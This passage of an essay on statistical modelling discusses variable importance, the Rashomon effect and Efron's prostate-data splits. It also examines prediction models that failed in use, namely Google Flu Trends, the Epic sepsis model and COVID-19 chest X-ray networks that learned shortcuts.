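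The comparison on variable 12 alone also shows roughly how noisy these figures are. If the variable is ascites, which the data file records only as present or absent, any method can make just two different predictions from it. Logistic regression and the forest should then make nearly the same mistakes, yet their error rates differ by 1.4 percentage points. Different random test splits could easily produce a gap that large.

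The main gap of 5.1 points is too large for that explanation, but it amounts to only about eight patients, since logistic regression made roughly 27 mistakes and the forest 19. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of the luck in how Breiman split the patients, but not the luck in which 155 patients he had. Suppose the two models disagreed on 20 patients, and the forest was right about 14 of them and logistic regression about 6. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Breiman did not report how many patients the models disagreed on, so the forest's advantage is plausible but not established.

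### What does "important" mean?

Efron also asked in what sense variable 12, 17 or 19 is "important" or "not important". Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him on and off for quite a while and that importance "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition". Efron later called the task of deciding which inputs matter "attribution".

A variable's importance can be defined as the accuracy a model loses when an analyst deletes the variable and refits. By that definition neither ascites nor albumin matters much, because each can replace the other. Breiman preferred shuffling a variable's values because this method identifies both as important. A forest that uses both variables makes more mistakes when the values of either are shuffled.

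Shuffling has its own problem with correlated variables, because it creates combinations that almost no real patient has, such as severe ascites with a normal albumin level. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) compares this to judging the importance of pregnancy from a model's predictions for pregnant men. The model has few or no such cases to learn from, so its predictions for them are unreliable. One of the paper's simulations used ten inputs with known weights, and two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. The random forest's permutation scores ranked those two above three others with the same true weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. A linear model fitted to the same data ranked the inputs correctly.

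Correlation can also lower the scores. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, a mathematical study from 2013, shows that when several inputs share the same information, each gets a smaller score. The more of these inputs there are, the faster their scores fall.

In the 2013 study's linear case, two equally informative inputs with a correlation of 0.9 each score about 28% of what they would if uncorrelated, so a less informative input can outrank them. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) gives an example from liver disease, in which a forest assigned almost no importance to two variables that measure albumin and globulins, another group of blood proteins. The paper calls this "clearly not appropriate" because doctors know that these proteins reflect how well the liver works. Nobody could have reached that judgement from the forest's scores.

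A common fix is to shuffle a variable only among patients who have similar values of the variables correlated with it. This avoids creating most of the impossible patients. But as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out, it can badly underestimate the importance of correlated variables, for the same reason that deleting a variable and refitting the model does.

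Breiman's best evidence for variables 12 and 17 comes from the models he refitted with one variable at a time, because these were never used to predict outcomes for patients with impossible combinations of values. Even so, their error rates are probably a little too low, since he chose the two variables using the same patients he then tested them on.

### Many good models

Hoadley, a credit-scoring analyst, doubted that importance is a property of a variable. He argued that if a variable is important in one black-box model, someone can usually build an equally accurate one without it. This is a version of the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident.

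Breiman gave the example of an analyst who has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three imaginary equations of this kind, which used variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. An analyst who saw only one of them would be wrongly confident about which variables matter.

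The effect also occurs with decision trees and neural networks. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate. His remedy was to combine many competing models, as a random forest does, which makes the predictions more stable and usually more accurate.

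The cost is that people can no longer follow the result. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, and supported this with test errors on ten data sets, including these:

| Data set | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
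| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

The forest was more accurate every time, but on the diabetes data the gain was only about one percentage point. The table also compares forests with only one way of growing a tree, so another simple model might have done as well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that where many different models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple. Hoadley had a practical counterexample. His large logistic regression for credit had 162 weights, only one of them statistically significant, and slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000.

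### When a false model predicts better

Breiman concluded from the hepatitis data and two other examples that "higher predictive accuracy is associated with more reliable information about the underlying data mechanism". This is persuasive as a warning against drawing conclusions from a model that predicts poorly. Logistic regression with all 19 variables made only about five fewer mistakes than predicting that every patient would survive, and a researcher who had not checked this might have published variables 7 and 11 as the main factors in surviving hepatitis.

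The positive half is harder to defend. Shmueli points out in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that explaining an outcome and predicting it can call for different variables. She describes a study of what determines the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. The study left out the number of bidders because it depends on the bidders' own choices. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would want to include the number of bidders so far.

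Shmueli's most important argument is that a false model can predict better than the true one, even when both use the same data. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the expected error for a new case has three parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The noise is variation that no model could predict from the inputs. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over endless fresh samples, and it comes from assuming the wrong form for the model. Variance measures how much the predictions would change from one sample to the next. Someone looking for an explanation wants as little bias as possible, but someone who only wants accurate predictions can accept some bias if it reduces variance by more.

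Suppose the true relationship is $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance 1 and the two inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The second input has a small effect, $\beta_2 = 0.15$. An analyst with 25 cases estimates each weight with a variance of about $1/25 = 0.04$. Leaving out the second input adds an average squared bias of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ to the predictions but removes about 0.04 of variance.

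| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True: both inputs | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| False: second input left out | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 1.0625 |

The false model predicts better, although it implies that the second input does nothing. With *n* cases, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation *r* between the inputs, leaving out the second input improves prediction roughly when

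$$n\,\beta_2^2\,(1-r^2) < \sigma^2$$

In this example the true model becomes the better predictor at about 45 cases. Correlation between the inputs helps the false model. With 25 cases and uncorrelated inputs, leaving out an effect improves prediction only if the effect is smaller than 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit rises to about 0.46, because the first input then accounts for most of the omitted effect. If that correlation breaks down where someone uses the model, the omitted effect adds to the prediction error.

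Shmueli lists noisy data, small samples, weak effects and highly correlated inputs as conditions in which a false model can predict better than the true one, and the hepatitis data have most of them. So although logistic regression predicted better with variable 12 alone, this is not evidence that the other 18 variables have no effect on survival. Nor is the forest's lower error evidence that it describes the disease more correctly.

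Accuracy can still help in judging an explanation. Shmueli recommends using the best predictive model as a benchmark, since an explanatory model that predicts far less accurately is probably missing something. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) goes further and defends choosing between models by their predictions, but its full title limits the claim to one family of regression models that are already "causally consistent". A modeller therefore has to get the causal structure right first, and can't do that from the hepatitis records alone. Ascites and low albumin are common signs of a failing liver, which is enough to make them good predictors of death. If a doctor drained the fluid from a patient's abdomen, variable 12 (ascites) would change and the forest might predict survival, but the liver would be just as damaged.

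## Efron's prostate cancer data: from 2% to 24% error by changing the split

Nearly twenty years after commenting on Breiman's paper, Bradley Efron returned to the argument in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), which separates three uses of a statistical model. In a model of very sick newborn babies, prediction means saying whether the next baby will live. Estimation means working out how the chance of death changes with, say, birth weight. Attribution means deciding which of the recorded measurements matter, traditionally with a significance test.

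Efron admitted that Breiman had foreseen the success of prediction algorithms better than he had. He then tried several of these algorithms on small data sets, which he thought reveal a new method's limits better than huge ones do.

### The same men, split in two ways

One data set came from a study of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. The study used microarrays to measure the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. Efron randomly split the men into a training set and a test set, each with 26 patients and 25 healthy men. A random forest of 100 trees misclassified one of the 51 men in the test set.

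He also tried boosting, which adds up many small trees, choosing each new one to improve the fit of the sum so far. Each of his trees split only once, on one gene, and by itself would have done little better than a coin toss. With 400 trees, boosting made two mistakes.

A single random split can give a low error by chance, so Efron tested the forest on 100 random splits. It most often made two mistakes, and at worst seven. He reported an average error of 3.7%, but the counts he printed add up to only 90 splits, with an average error of 4.1%. Either average is a fairer estimate of the forest's error than 2%.

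Then he broke the usual rule that the split should be random. He trained on the 26 patients and 25 healthy men with the lowest ID numbers and tested on the rest.

| Method | Mistakes, random split | Mistakes, split by ID number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 1 of 51 (2%) | 12 of 51 (24%) |
| Boosting | 2 of 51 (4%) | 14 of 51 (28%) |

Calling every man a patient would give an error rate of 49%, so the forest still had some value for the men with high numbers. But it was far less accurate than under the random split, where its diagnoses were nearly perfect. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the original rule to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

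Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the ID numbers had no connection with the measurements, the ordered split would be just another random split, with about a 1 in 91 chance of turning out worse than 90 others. In the slides for an earlier lecture, *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2019) compared the 50 earliest men with the 50 latest and found error rates of 24% for the forest and 29% for boosting. These were nearly the same men, so the earlier run is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that the result does not depend on exactly where the data are split.

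The cause is less certain. Efron guessed that the study had enrolled the men in order of their ID numbers and that its methods had drifted slightly over time. Among the healthy men, one of the main patterns of variation in gene activity rose with ID number, but he found no such trend among the patients. A drift in one group could still raise the error, because the forest relies on differences between the two groups, which the drift would change. The ID numbers might also reflect something other than time, such as where each man was examined.

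Efron also suspected that these algorithms are especially vulnerable to such changes. They combine many weak predictors, which he thought might be more short-lived than the few strong ones that traditional analysts look for. He called this "a reasonable conjecture (but no more than that)".

Whatever the cause, a random split would have hidden the problem, because it puts men with low and high numbers in both halves. Efron gave Google's flu predictor as a notorious example of this kind of trouble. It did better than the official US figures for a few years and then failed badly. He also mentioned a 2019 study by Brinker and colleagues in which neural networks classified images of melanoma, a skin cancer, more accurately than dermatologists. Brinker's team had also selected its test set at random, and acknowledged that this was a limitation.

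### Predictors that last a month

To show how a random test set can mislead, Efron simulated a study in which every useful predictor is temporary. One subject arrives each day for 400 days, alternating between treatment and control, and a microarray measures 200 genes. Most of the measurements are noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each gene has, on average, one active episode, which starts at a random time and lasts 30 days. During the episode, the gene's mean is 2 for treated subjects and −2 for controls, or the reverse, at random. An active gene therefore separates the two groups very well until its episode ends.

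Efron first trained a random forest on 320 randomly chosen days and tested it on the other 80. The test error was 19%. He then trained a forest on days 1 to 320 and tested it on days 321 to 400, and the error rose to about 45%, not much better than guessing.

The random split gives a lower error because it puts about 24 of an episode's 30 days in the training set and 6 in the test set. If a high value of some gene goes with treatment on the 24 days, it does on the other 6 too. In the split by time, the training data end at day 320, before most of the later episodes begin. Only an episode already under way on day 320 can help prediction, and it ends by day 349 at the latest.

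Efron concluded that predicting cases that lie among the recorded ones (interpolation) is easier than predicting cases beyond them (extrapolation). A random test set measures only how well a model interpolates, but a doctor who will use the model on next year's patients needs to know how well it extrapolates. Breiman's ozone team had tested extrapolation by holding back the last two years of data.

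The simulation is contrived, as Efron said. It shows that a random forest can predict accurately on a randomly chosen test set by using relationships that will soon disappear, but it doesn't show that this happened with the prostate data.

### Does a traditional model last longer?

Efron did have evidence that older methods also lose accuracy. *Derivation and validation of a prognostic score for neonatal mortality in Ethiopia* (Mediratta, Amare and colleagues, 2020), which he co-authored, studied newborns in intensive care in Gondar. In the first year the researchers recorded 812 babies, of whom 207 died. After preliminary tests and discussions with medical scientists, they cut 81 candidate measurements to 11. A logistic regression on these had a cross-validated error rate of 20%. When Efron applied the first year's rule to 246 babies from the second year, the error rate was 22%.

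He also refitted the regression to the second year's babies. The coefficients of all six measurements that had been statistically significant in the first year kept the same sign, although those for birth weight and the Apgar score (a quick rating of a newborn's condition) shrank by more than half. With only 246 babies, chance could explain changes of that size. Efron thought the analysis had found "something of more than immediate interest", which seems fair.

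The comparison is weak evidence for his conjecture, even though the regression's error rose by only two points and the forest's by about twenty. Chance alone could move the regression's difference between the two years by about six points either way, so it might have lost no accuracy or as much as eight points.

The regression also started with a smaller advantage over a crude guess. Predicting that every baby would live gives an error rate of 25.5% in the first year, only 5.5 points worse than the regression. If the death rate stayed the same, the regression lost roughly a third of that advantage. The forest lost a little under half of its advantage over predicting that every man was a patient. By this measure, the two models degraded by similar amounts.

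The studies also differed in almost everything else, including the disease, the number of training cases and the size of the change between training and testing. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model under the same change. Efron fitted a forest to the data on the first-year babies and got an error rate of 17%, but he reported no result for it on the second-year babies.

Efron also tried the lasso on the prostate data. The lasso is a regression method that sets most of the weights to exactly zero and keeps a few strong predictors. On the random split it made 13 mistakes, one more than the forest made on the split by ID number. Efron did not report the lasso's result on the split by ID number, which would have tested his conjecture much more directly. Even if the lasso's error had not risen at all on that split, it would have had no clear advantage over the forest there.

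### Deleting the important genes

A model that diagnoses cancer from gene activity seems likely to show which genes are involved in the disease. The forest's trees had split on 348 of the 6,033 genes, and gene 1031 had the highest importance score. Efron deleted the highest-ranked genes, grew a new forest from the rest and counted its mistakes on the 51 test cases.

| Genes deleted | Mistakes |
|---:|---:|
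| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 160 | 2 |
| 348 | 0 |

After Efron removed all 348 genes, the new forest used 364 others and made no mistakes. He removed those too, and a forest grown from the remaining 5,321 genes made only one mistake.

So none of the 712 genes was necessary for accurate prediction. Hoadley had made the same point about single variables in credit scoring, but here it held for hundreds of genes at once. Efron inferred that a great many genes are weakly correlated with prostate cancer and that many combinations of them predict it almost perfectly.

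This makes the forest's list a poor guide to causes. A gene's activity might differ between the groups because the gene helps to cause cancer, because a tumour changes its activity, or because it responds to some other gene. Any of these differences would be equally useful to the forest for prediction. A real cause can be redundant for prediction if many of its effects are also in the data, so the deletions do not show that the top-ranked genes are irrelevant to the disease. Efron used the random split throughout, so he did not show how many of the replacement genes would have worked on the men with high ID numbers.

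For attribution he preferred to examine one gene at a time. He gave each gene a score *z* that compares patients with healthy men. For a gene with no connection to cancer, the score follows a standard bell curve. He then estimated the chance that a gene with a given score is unconnected, known as the local false discovery rate:

$$\text{fdr}(z) \approx \frac{\varphi(z)}{f(z)}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *f* is the height of the curve for all 6,033 scores. The ratio is close to 1 when unconnected genes alone would produce nearly as many scores around *z* as the data contain. It was about 0.13 at a score of 4, and it was at or below the conventional limit of 0.20 for 29 genes.

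When Efron ran the lasso on all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest also had large scores. The lasso had therefore produced a useful list of candidates despite predicting badly, while the forest, which predicted very well, had not. This counts against Breiman's claim that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. It is not decisive, because nobody had an independent list of the genes involved, and two traditional methods can agree and both be wrong.

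### Why prediction is easier

Efron suspected that the algorithms do so well partly because prediction is easier than estimation or attribution. He thought this was hard to establish in general, so he offered two examples.

Suppose 25 independent measurements come from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre μ. The natural estimate of μ is their mean, which has an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The median, the middle value when the measurements are in order, has an expected squared error about π/2 times as large, or 0.063, an increase of 57%.

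Now use the same two estimates to predict the next measurement, *X*. As in Shmueli's breakdown of prediction error, the expected error is the noise, here 1, plus the error of the estimate $\hat\mu$:

$$E\big[(X-\hat\mu)^2\big] = 1 + E\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big]$$

This gives an error of 1.04 for the mean and 1.063 for the median, which is only 2% worse. Most of the error is noise, so crude methods can predict almost as well as the best one.

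The difference between the mean and the median returns when predicting the average of many new measurements, because much of their randomness cancels out. The median is 16% worse than the mean at predicting the average of 10 new measurements and 46% worse for 100. An inefficient method that is good enough for predicting one patient's result may be noticeably worse than an efficient one at predicting a hospital's average.

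His second example compares prediction with attribution. Imagine a microarray with $N_0$ useless genes and $N_1$ useful ones. All measurements are independent with variance 1. A useful gene averages a small amount *a* in sick people and −*a* in healthy ones, while a useless gene averages zero in both. A very simple rule adds up all of a new person's measurements and predicts illness if the total is positive. For a sick person the total averages $aN_1$, and if useful genes are rare its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{N_0}$. The chance of a mistake is then roughly

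$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\,N_1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *t*. The rule stays accurate as the number of useless genes grows, provided that the number of useful ones grows in proportion to its square root. Efron's own derivation gives more weight to the genes most likely to be useful, which improves accuracy but leaves this relationship the same.

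Attribution is harder because each gene has to stand out by itself. Let $f_1(z)$ and $f_0(z)$ be the heights at *z* of the curves for useful and useless genes' scores. The probability that a gene with score *z* is useful is

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{N_0}{N_1}\cdot\dfrac{f_0(z)}{f_1(z)}}$$

Suppose useful genes score 2.5 on average and a particular gene scores 3. That score is about 79 times as likely for a useful gene as for a useless one. If there are 10 useless genes for every useful one, the gene has an 89% chance of being useful. If there are 1,000, the chance is only 7%, although the evidence about the gene is the same.

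Efron's result, in which *O* means "of the order of", is that the two tasks require

$$\text{prediction: } N_1 = O\big(N_0^{1/2}\big), \qquad \text{attribution: } N_1 = O(N_0)$$

If the number of useless genes quadruples, prediction needs twice as many useful genes as before, while attribution needs four times as many. Prediction can combine weak evidence from many genes without identifying which ones supplied it.

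The calculation assumes independent genes and a fixed number of patients. The scores of useful genes rise with the number of patients, so attribution can succeed in a large enough study even if very few of the predictors are useful. Efron described a study by Ikram and colleagues that tested about a million genetic variants in 15,358 people for a link with narrow blood vessels in the eye. Only 179 variants passed a threshold strict enough for a million tests, and they clustered at five places on the genome.

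### Replies from other statisticians

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, one of several published replies to Efron's paper, saw "more of a continuum" between the old and new methods and thought that combining them could improve both. The lasso, one of the techniques they are known for, supports their view because it is a form of linear regression in which an algorithm chooses the predictors, from thousands of candidates if necessary. Efron noted that the three had also connected boosting to logistic regression.

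Two other discussants objected to Efron's contrast between traditional methods, which seek lasting truth, and algorithms, which seek accuracy that may be short-lived. In his rejoinder, Efron (2020) quoted their remark that the "truth" in traditional regression "is rarely justified or validated". They argued that accurate predictions are often the main evidence for a regression formula, so regression needs test sets just as much as a random forest does. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts a model merely because it is traditional. Breiman's salary example showed how easily readers accept a regression that nobody has checked.

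Efron conceded that there was more "connective tissue" between the two cultures than he had acknowledged, but he still believed that traditional regression and the prediction algorithms were disconnected.

The same two discussants agreed with Efron that a random split can be far too optimistic. But they thought the choice between random and ordered splits mattered less than whether the test cases represent those the model will be used on. Efron had made a similar suggestion about a set of 75 supernovas, exploding stars close enough to Earth for astronomers to determine their brightness directly. Astronomers want to predict the brightness of much more distant supernovas from their light spectra, so he suggested using the farthest of the 75 as the test set. This would be a harder and more relevant test than a random split, although even these are much closer than the supernovas astronomers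 want to predict.

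## Influenza searches, sepsis alerts and chest X-rays: accurate predictors that failed in use

Efron used Google's flu predictor as an example of an algorithm that stopped working. Its developers had built it on data from earlier weeks and tested it on later ones, which is the kind of test Efron recommended. It passed, but the test was not hard enough to reveal that the predictor would later fail.

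### Google Flu Trends

Every week in the flu season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates what percentage of visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, and publishes the figure one to two weeks later. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google's engineers used people's searches to estimate the same percentage within about a day.

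They counted how often people in each part of the country made each of the 50 million most common searches. For every search and each of nine regions, they fitted a regression with a single input:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

*P* is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of all searches that use that exact phrase, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The engineers fitted 450 million regressions in all. They used no knowledge of influenza to rank the searches, only how closely the resulting estimates followed the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting.

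The engineers then combined the top-ranked searches, trying different numbers of them, and got the best fit with 45. All 45 were related to flu, for example to its symptoms, complications or remedies. Of the next 55 searches, 19 were unrelated to flu. Some of these were about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The fit dropped sharply when the engineers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

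All of this used 128 weeks of data ending in March 2007. The engineers had set aside 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, for the final test. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, and no region had a correlation below 0.92.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the 42 weeks covered little more than one winter. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, so a predictor that always gave twice the true figure would have a perfect correlation of 1.

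In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter season. Google revised the model that year, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's.

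### Why the flu estimates went wrong

Lazer and colleagues blamed the 2009 miss on overfitting and called the model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google had searched 50 million phrases for matches to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), so some phrases were very likely to match by chance.

Overfitting may have contributed, but the seasonal explanation fits the evidence better. Phrases that had matched the first four winters by accident should have done worse in the fifth, yet the average correlation rose from 0.90 in the weeks used for fitting to 0.97 in the test. A winter detector would pass that test because flu and winter arrived together in every year of the data. It would fail only when flu came out of season, so testing on more ordinary winters would not have exposed the problem.

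The overestimates after 2011 probably had another cause, Google's changes to its own search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and by February 2012 it was also showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Either change could increase flu-related searches without any more people falling ill. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the predictor's errors. This is good circumstantial evidence, but Google never published the 45 searches, so outsiders could not check whether these phrases were among them.

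People may also have changed their searches on their own. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that searches by worried but healthy people might inflate the estimates, and the most common explanation for the errors of 2012–13 was panic caused by news coverage. Lazer and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause because the errors lasted more than two years. They added that the revised model had performed well during earlier scares, including bird flu in 2005–06. This second argument is weaker because Google already had the CDC's figures for that winter when it revised the model.

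Whatever the causes, a much simpler method would have done better. Lazer and colleagues built a model that used only the CDC's own earlier figures and the time of year, and compared the average errors:

| Method | Average error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---:|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Three-week-old CDC data estimated current flu levels better than Google did. Flu usually changes gradually from week to week, so an old figure is still a good estimate. Ginsberg's team did not report this comparison, and a correlation of 0.97 is much less impressive if last month's official figures would have done about as well.

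The combined method also corrected for Google's recent mistakes. If Google estimated 6% two weeks ago and the CDC now reports 3% for that week, this week's estimate is probably too high as well. The combined method's error was about a quarter lower than the error from using the CDC figures alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Google announced further changes in October 2013, but "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", a follow-up paper on the 2013–14 season, reported that the system still had problems.

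### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a logistic regression model that recalculates every hospital patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

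Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. This was an external validation, a test by people outside the company on patients from a hospital of their own choosing. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the published figures give these results:

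| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. In most of the cases it caught, doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

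Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two sides counted different things as predictions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the ones government agencies use and discarded scores that the model produced after a clinician had acted.

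The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an order predicts a sepsis diagnosis well but is of little use as a warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a second Michigan study of about 77,000 inpatients, the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston.

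Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the company's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis. That seems fair, and it means that distribution shift was only part of the problem. The model could have predicted sepsis perfectly by Epic's definition at Michigan and still have given doctors little information they didn't already have.

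### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version based on boosted trees, the kind of method that Efron tried on the prostate data. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The old version ran in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

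| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected, or raise far more alarms.

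These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

An AUC also depends on which patients are compared. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a retrained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis the hospitals had trained it on, and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where the decision is harder, the AUC was 0.75.

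How researchers count predictions can matter even more. A patient who stays for a week gets 672 scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in two ways. The usual analysis uses one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest in the whole stay for patients who didn't develop it. This analysis gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one.

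The second analysis tested, for each hour of a stay, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first analysis made the model look better partly because patients without sepsis had a median stay of less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert. Dutta's team got an AUC of 0.84 from a similar analysis of individual predictions. Their hospitals had retrained the model, while Tufts used Epic's standard version, which may explain part of the difference.

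Many hospitals silence alerts for some hours after each one to reduce their number, and Wong and colleagues recommended this in their 2026 study. In the Tufts data, silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm silences a later, correct one. A model's accuracy in use therefore depends on the hospital's choices as well as on the model.

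### Chest X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. Most failed before reaching patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recounts that a review one year into the pandemic found no such models fit for clinical use.

To find out why, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network and its training data. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from a public collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and those without it came from 112,120 images taken at a single US hospital. The network could therefore identify the COVID-19 X-rays by anything that differed consistently between the two collections, such as how patients stood or how the images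 were cropped.

The network did very well on held-out images from the same two collections, but it lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers then mapped the parts of each image that most affected the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges and the small marker that labels the left or right side of the body. The marker's style differed between the collections. To check whether the network used these features, the researchers edited the images. Giving an X-ray a marker of the style more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

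Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. There was another possible explanation for the poor results in Valencia. Images from scientific papers may show unusually obvious disease, whereas the Valencia X-rays came from patients who had tested positive, even if their lungs looked normal. But when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, the gap remained. It was no smaller for a simpler network or for a logistic regression on features extracted from the images.

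Collecting the data more carefully did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a second network only on images from Valencia, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region. It too did well on held-out images from Valencia and poorly on the other collection.

A network can pass a test at a new hospital by using shortcuts, if the same shortcuts work there. The networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and appear to detect the disease. Patient positioning also differed between sick and healthy people in similar ways in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. They measured the half of the performance that was lost in Valencia, but relied on judgement to estimate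 how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

Researchers can look for some shortcuts before they build a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a model can distinguish COVID-19 images from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can find only shortcuts that someone thinks to test for.

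### Equal test scores, different rules

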